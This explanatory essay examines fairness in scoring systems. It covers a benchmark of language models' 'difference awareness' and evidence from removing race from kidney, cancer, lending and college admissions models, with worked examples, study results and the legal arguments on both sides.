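Every audit so far assumes that a fair model gives the same answer when the group changes. Wang, Phan and colleagues argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that this assumption is sometimes wrong. In one of their examples, a shop bans its staff from wearing headwear. American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the shop can refuse a baseball cap more easily than a hijab. A model that treated the two alike would pass a test of identical treatment but give the wrong legal advice.

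They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models rewarded ignoring group differences, so they wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. The right answer distinguishes between groups for only half the questions in each set. Some questions concern facts, such as which religious groups have a stronger claim to asylum from a particular country. Others depend on values, such as whose costume at a party would be offensive.

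Two scores summarise the answers. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model makes the right one. Contextual awareness is the number of right distinctions divided by that number plus the number of distinctions the model makes where it shouldn't. If a model makes the right distinction on 700 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly distinguishes on 100 of the others, it scores 0.70 on difference awareness and 700/800, or 0.88, on contextual awareness. A model that never distinguishes would pass every matched-pair audit but scores zero on difference awareness.

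Of ten models from 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on two popular fairness benchmarks, with scores of at least 0.95 out of 1, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every test, even on questions of fact. Given these instructions, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation then said that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences made the models also distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

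A defender of individual fairness could reply that these cases show only that the similarity metric should include religion when the question is about religious accommodation. Someone who wears a hijab and someone who wears a baseball cap would then not be a matched pair for the shop's decision. The reply works, but the designer must still decide in advance when group membership is relevant, and Wang, Phan and colleagues found that models make that judgment badly. Some of the answers the researchers count as correct are also contested. One set of questions assumes that employers should make a greater effort to recruit groups that are underrepresented in an occupation, which many people would reject. The researchers acknowledge the disagreement and advise users to choose the sets whose values they share instead of averaging all eight.

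## Removing group membership from medical, lending and admissions models

The most common way to make a real scoring system's procedure fairer is to remove the protected attribute. American hospitals, lenders and colleges have done this, some by choice and some because the law required it. A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have been giving up tools that take race into account, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). These reforms provide evidence of how removing the attribute affects real patients, borrowers and students, but other rules often changed at the same time, so the effects are hard to isolate.

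### The kidney formula

Doctors usually estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, using a formula based on age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Until 2021 the recommended US formula also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because earlier studies had found higher creatinine in Black participants than in other participants with the same kidney function. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* traces this adjustment to a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle. The first version of the adjustment dates from 1999 and relied on studies with few Black patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

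The multiplier mattered a great deal for transplants. Waiting time largely decides who gets a kidney from a deceased donor, and it starts when a patient's estimate is 20 or lower or when they begin dialysis. Suppose two 50-year-old men, one Black and one white, both have a creatinine level of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre. The formulas give these estimates, in millilitres of blood filtered per minute for a standard body size.

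| Formula | Black man | White man |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 20.7 | 17.9 |
| 2009 formula without the multiplier | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| 2021 formula, refitted without race | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Under the 2009 formula, only the white man could start accumulating waiting time. Some hospitals deleted the multiplier. The researchers behind the formula instead refitted it to the same data without race, which gave both men an estimate between the two old ones. Either change removes the treatment component of the difference between two people with the same blood test result, age and sex.

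The new formula's errors differ more between the groups, though. The researchers compared the estimates with direct measurements in 4,050 other people. The 2009 formula was too high by a median of 3.7 units for Black participants and 0.5 for everyone else. The 2021 formula was too low by 3.6 units for Black participants and too high by 3.9 for the others. The gap between the groups' errors grew from about 3 units to more than 7, and changed direction.

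If two patients' kidneys work equally well, the new formula, which omits race, will usually make the Black patient look sicker. Whether the formula treats similar patients similarly depends on whether "similar" means having the same blood test result or the same kidney function. Underestimating kidney function helps Black patients who need a transplant, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug.

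A better measurement may avoid much of this conflict. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, pooled earlier studies and found that race-free formulas based on cystatin C, another substance in the blood, had an average error of only 0.5 units in Black participants and 0.1 in others. This evidence is promising but limited, because the averages come from a handful of studies and one of the formulas was off by 4.7 units in Black participants.

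### What happened to transplants

OPTN, the network that sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based formulas for estimating kidney function from July 27, 2022. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the ban with the two years after. Black patients' share of kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. The share of new Black candidates who joined the waiting list before they needed dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. The table shows the chance of receiving a kidney from a deceased donor within a year of joining the list, for people who joined in the year before the ban and the year after.

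| Candidates | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% | +3.2 |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% | +1.2 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% | +0.9 |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% | +3.3 |

Li concludes that the changes were largely what the policy intended. But Asian candidates gained as much as Black candidates, and the new formula can't explain their gain because it generally gives non-Black patients higher estimates than before. Something else must have improved their chances, and it may have helped Black candidates too. If Black candidates would have gained as much as white candidates did even without the reform, the reform could account for about 2 points of their 3.2-point gain. Deaths on the waiting list fell for Black candidates, but also for every other group, and Li doesn't attribute the decline to the policy.

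In a second reform that overlapped with the ban, OPTN sought to restore waiting time that Black candidates had lost under the old formula. From January 2023, it required hospitals to search their records for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier. According to SRTR, a national registry of transplant patients, the hospital must document a past estimate that was above 20 with the race-based formula and would have been 20 or lower without it. The candidate's waiting time then starts from the date of that estimate. Only Black candidates are eligible, so OPTN had to use race to correct the harm done by the old formula.

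Hospitals had changed more than 6,100 waiting times by July 2023, according to UNOS's *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities*. By June 2025 the number was 21,119. HealthDay reports a total of 51,061 years of added waiting time, an average of about 2.4 years each. The median was 1.7 years.

Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after this second reform, using other candidates as a comparison group for Black candidates. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off, while the rate for other candidates didn't change significantly. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison alone, because a general improvement in transplant care should have helped both groups. But it is evidence about the effect of returning waiting time, not of removing race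 from the formula.

The Inquirer quotes a doctor outside the study who took the findings to suggest that nobody else was harmed. That may be right, since the total number of transplants was rising. But Black candidates were only 31% of the list. If every additional kidney they received would otherwise have gone to the other 69%, that group's transplant rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000, which would be hard to detect.

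Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any extra time. Some had reached kidney failure before anyone tested them. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) describes research by Jesse Schold, who found that the share varied between transplant centres. Schold suggests that patients with better access to care probably had more old test results for the hospital to find. If so, the remedy was more likely to help Black patients who already had better access to care.

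### Cancer models that did worse without race

Removing race from a formula can also make its predictions worse for minority patients. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied models that predict whether bowel cancer will return after surgery. Doctors use these predictions to decide who needs closer monitoring. Among the 4,230 patients studied, all from one Californian health system, the cancer came back within three years in 9.5% of white patients, 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients.

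Khor and colleagues built one model without race and one with it, and flagged anyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%. Each cell in the table gives the result without race, then with it.

| Patients | Recurrences missed | False alarms among patients with no recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% |
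| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% |

The model without race missed recurrences two to four times as often in the minority groups as among white patients. It also underestimated the risk of recurrence for high-risk Black patients, and including race largely corrected this. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race can lead to worse care for minority patients.

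The case is weaker than that conclusion implies. Including race narrowed the gap in missed recurrences between the best-served and worst-served groups from 8.9 to 7.6 points, a change well within the margin of error. It also widened the gap in false alarms from 5.6 to 17.8 points. Averaging the two gaps, as the equalized odds gap does, makes the model with race look less fair. The study's defence, that a missed recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test, is reasonable here.

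The numbers of patients are also small. About 76 Black patients had a recurrence, so the improvement from 8.3% to 7.0% amounts to one person. Including race led the model to miss about ten more recurrences among white patients and about ten fewer among everyone else, so the total hardly changed. Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs recurrences caught against unnecessary monitoring. Including race increased it for Hispanic and Asian patients and reduced it for white and Black patients.

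*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* reports a similar trade-off. With race included, the model assigned a higher-risk category to more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced breast cancer, but to fewer of the Asian and white women who would. Removing race therefore changes which patients a model misses, and whether the result is fairer depends partly on how much each group already suffers from the disease.

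### When the records are worse for one group

Race can also be useful to a model because other information is less reliable for some patients. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, looked at family history of bowel cancer among 77,836 adults in the American South. Black participants had slightly higher cancer rates than white participants, but only 5.9% reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of white participants. Black participants were also more likely to say they didn't know their family history.

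Among white participants, a reported family history multiplied the odds of developing cancer within ten years by 1.74. Among Black participants it made no difference (0.98). A model without race has to use one figure for everyone, in this case 1.26, which is too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. The model also counts a blank family history as the same evidence of lower risk in both groups, although for a Black patient it is more likely to mean that nobody asked or knew.

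When Zink and colleagues added race to their model, the share of Black people among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Black participants made up 69.1% of the study, so the race-blind model had placed too few of them in the high-risk half. If doctors had used that model to decide whom to screen, they would have applied the same procedure to everyone but tested a smaller share of Black participants than of others, even though Black participants had more cancer.

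Poor records probably explain only a small part of that change. The second model could also raise every Black participant's predicted risk, and it raised the odds by 38% for those without a recorded family history. If twice as many Black participants had a family history as reported one, and it raised their odds by 80%, as it did for white participants in that model, the unrecorded cases would raise the average odds of those without a recorded history by only about 5%. Zink and colleagues say the rest probably comes from differences in screening, access to care and environment. The gain in accuracy was also small, from 60.6% to 61.3% in the chance of ranking a random participant who developed cancer above a random one who didn't. The study compares predictions, so it can't show whether more Black patients would have been screened or survived.

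### A race-blind algorithm with the wrong target

A model that doesn't use race can still produce very unequal outcomes. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm left out race and applied one rule to everybody, but it used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Black patients had used less care largely because they faced barriers to getting it, as *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* explains.

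Suppose a white patient and a Black patient each have four chronic illnesses, and the white patient will cost $10,000 next year while the Black patient will cost $7,000. If the programme admits anyone expected to cost at least $8,000, only the white patient gets in. A Black patient would need to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in real data: among people with the same score, Black patients had more uncontrolled illness. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have approved it.

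The researchers then trained models on other targets, still without using race. When they predicted the number of active chronic conditions instead of total cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. With the manufacturer, they tried a target that combined health and cost, which cut their measure of the bias by 84%.

This evidence is unusually direct because Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores and the patients' later health, and could change the target while keeping everything else fixed. It shows that the biased target caused most of the disparity in scores, but it can't show whether the new scores improved anyone's health. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect target. People who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses, so some of the disparity may have remained hidden.

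### Mortgages

American lenders have long had to keep race out of their decisions. Weber and colleagues point out that, as a result, banks' compliance staff have to estimate customers' race from surnames and addresses to check for bias, using a method published by a federal regulator. Mortgages are an exception because applicants can volunteer their race, which lets researchers study the outcomes.

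Bartlett and colleagues compared lenders who meet borrowers in person with lenders who decide by algorithm. Weber and colleagues summarise the 2019 version of the study, which covered 3.2 million applications for home purchases and 10 million for refinancing. Lenders rejected at least 60.6% of Latino and African American applicants and 47.6% of everyone else. Among people who got loans, Latino and African American borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest on purchases and 0.036 more on refinancing. With algorithmic lenders, the differences were 0.053 and 0.020. On a $300,000 purchase loan, the extra interest is about $159 a year instead of $237. The algorithms also brought the groups' approval rates closer together.

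The price comparison used loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, agreed to guarantee for a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers have the same score and the same ratio, the lender has no reason connected with default risk to charge one of them more. The price gap is therefore good evidence of a treatment component, but it doesn't show what caused it. The researchers suspected that the algorithms picked up proxies such as neighbourhood or a reluctance to shop around. Interest rates also leave out upfront fees, which some borrowers pay in return for a lower rate.

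The approval figures are harder to interpret because the groups' finances differ. The study also compares different lenders, with different customers, rather than one lender before and after it removed human judgment. The advantage of algorithms looks less certain in the version published in 2022, which found that online lenders' price gaps were similar to other lenders' on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and smaller only on some federally insured loans.

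A rule that ignores sex can produce the same kind of dispute. In 2019 customers complained that the Apple credit card, issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women lower limits than men. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination. Weber and colleagues speculate that the bank looked at each applicant's own income and ignored the household's, which would penalise homemakers, most of whom are women. If so, removing sex from the model couldn't have fixed the problem, but counting household income might have.

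### College admissions

Many selective American colleges gave an advantage to applicants from underrepresented racial groups. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. In the terms of the earlier loan example, the colleges' treatment component favoured the groups that were behind, so removing it should widen the gap.

In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) used four years of applications to a selective, engineering-focused university to simulate removing race from an admissions model. The model ranked applicants by how likely they were to be admitted, so that staff could read the most promising files first. Removing race made the top-ranked pool less diverse but did not meaningfully improve its academic merit.

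They also checked how much each applicant's rank depended on chance, as Cooper and colleagues had done for criminal and credit records. Under any one policy, at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%, compared with 20% if chance had played no part. Removing race made the procedure more neutral in one respect but worse in another, because most applicants' ranks became more arbitrary.

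The simulation covers which files staff read first, not whom they admit. Lee and colleagues assume that staff fill places as they read, so equally good applicants lower in the order can lose out. The simulation also can't account for how people will respond to the ruling, for instance by writing more about their background in their essays or by applying elsewhere. Removing race also leaves other preferences in place. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that Asian applicants were less likely to get into selective colleges than white applicants with similar grades and scores, partly because colleges favoured the children of former students.

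Enrolment since the ruling has moved in the direction the simulation predicts, at least at the most selective colleges. *Black enrollment is waning at many elite colleges after affirmative action ban* (Binkley, 2025) covers 20 of them. At almost all of these, Black students were a smaller share of new students than in 2023, and at some, including Princeton, their number had fallen by nearly half. Bloomberg's *College Diversity Drops Again as Trump Ramps Up Scrutiny* (2026) covers 27 elite colleges. All but two had a smaller share of Black first-year students in autumn 2025 than in 2023, and 21 had a smaller share of Hispanic students.

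More Black and Hispanic students enrolled at four-year universities in autumn 2024 than the year before, according to the Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, even though Black enrolment fell or stayed flat at nearly all of the 85 most selective colleges. *New Data Show Shifting Enrollment Patterns After End of Race-Conscious Admissions* also reports that, in federal figures from more than 3,000 colleges, the largest shifts were at the most selective. This makes sense, because colleges that accept nearly everyone have little use for racial preferences. The ruling may therefore have affected which colleges Black students attend more than how many enrol.

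Enrolment depends on who applies, who is admitted and who accepts an offer, so these figures can't isolate the effect of removing race. Colleges were also changing their rules on test scores during the same years. But the decline is widespread among the colleges that had most reason to use racial preferences, so the ruling is the most likely main cause.

### The legal position

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means disproportionately harming a protected group through a policy that may apply to everyone but that the decision-maker can't justify. Removing race from a model helps defend against a claim of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact, while using race to narrow a gap in outcomes risks a disparate treatment claim. In April 2025 President Trump signed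 an executive order that told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to stop recognising disparate-impact claims under the main credit discrimination law, and in December the Justice Department dropped them from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money. Private plaintiffs and state officials can still bring cases, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015, and some states have their own laws.

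### The argument for using group membership

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a decision-maker who wants fairer outcomes should still make the most accurate predictions possible, using race as an input, and then apply the preference for fairness when choosing a cutoff for each group.

A model without group membership can rank applicants wrongly within the disadvantaged group, here called group B. Suppose test scores predict college success better than grades do in group B, and the best forecast is 0.7 × test + 0.3 × grades. An applicant from group B with a test score of 80 and grades of 60 has a forecast of 74, and one with a test score of 60 and grades of 80 has a forecast of 66. In the larger group A, expensive coaching has made test scores less informative, so a model trained on everyone without group membership might use 0.4 × test + 0.6 × grades.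 It gives the same two applicants 68 and 72 and admits the weaker one. Kleinberg and colleagues found, in data on American students, that including race could raise both the number of Black students admitted and the academic performance of the students chosen.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, examine a popular compromise in which engineers use the protected attribute to narrow gaps during training but leave it out of the finished model's inputs. In their example, an employer hires on work experience, and the men have more of it. Hair length is irrelevant to the job but correlated with sex. If the engineers train the model this way to hire men and women at equal rates, it scores applicants with long hair higher. The correction meant for women then benefits long-haired men and disadvantages short-haired women.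 Using sex openly would at least direct the help to women.

Both arguments convincingly show how to reach a chosen balance between groups with the least loss of accuracy. They do not show that the balance is worth pursuing, and the law often forbids the approach they support. A college that set different cutoffs by race would now violate the Supreme Court's ruling.

### The argument for blindness

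Supporters of blindness object to judging a person by the average of a group. Race is a social category, and a label such as "Asian" or "Black" covers people with very different ancestry, incomes and health. A model that uses race can lead doctors to mistake a difference caused by poverty or poor care for a biological one. The kidney multiplier, for example, stayed in use for two decades on thin evidence and delayed treatment for Black patients.

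Accuracy is also a poor argument for including race when the target is biased. Suppose a hospital predicts costs, and Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients because they get less care. If the other inputs don't fully account for this gap, adding race will make the cost predictions more accurate by lowering Black patients' scores. Zink and colleagues warn that race adjustments may not help when the recorded outcome is biased. Their argument for including race depends on having a trustworthy outcome (whether someone developed cancer) and inputs that were less reliable for one group.

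Race often stands in for something that people could measure instead. Khor and colleagues note that researchers have replaced race in some medical models without losing accuracy for any group, and measuring cystatin C may allow this in models of kidney function. Where no such replacement exists, they describe including race as a practical but short-term solution. For bowel cancer, a clinic could start by asking Black patients about their relatives as carefully as it asks white patients, which would make family history more useful to a model that doesn't use race.
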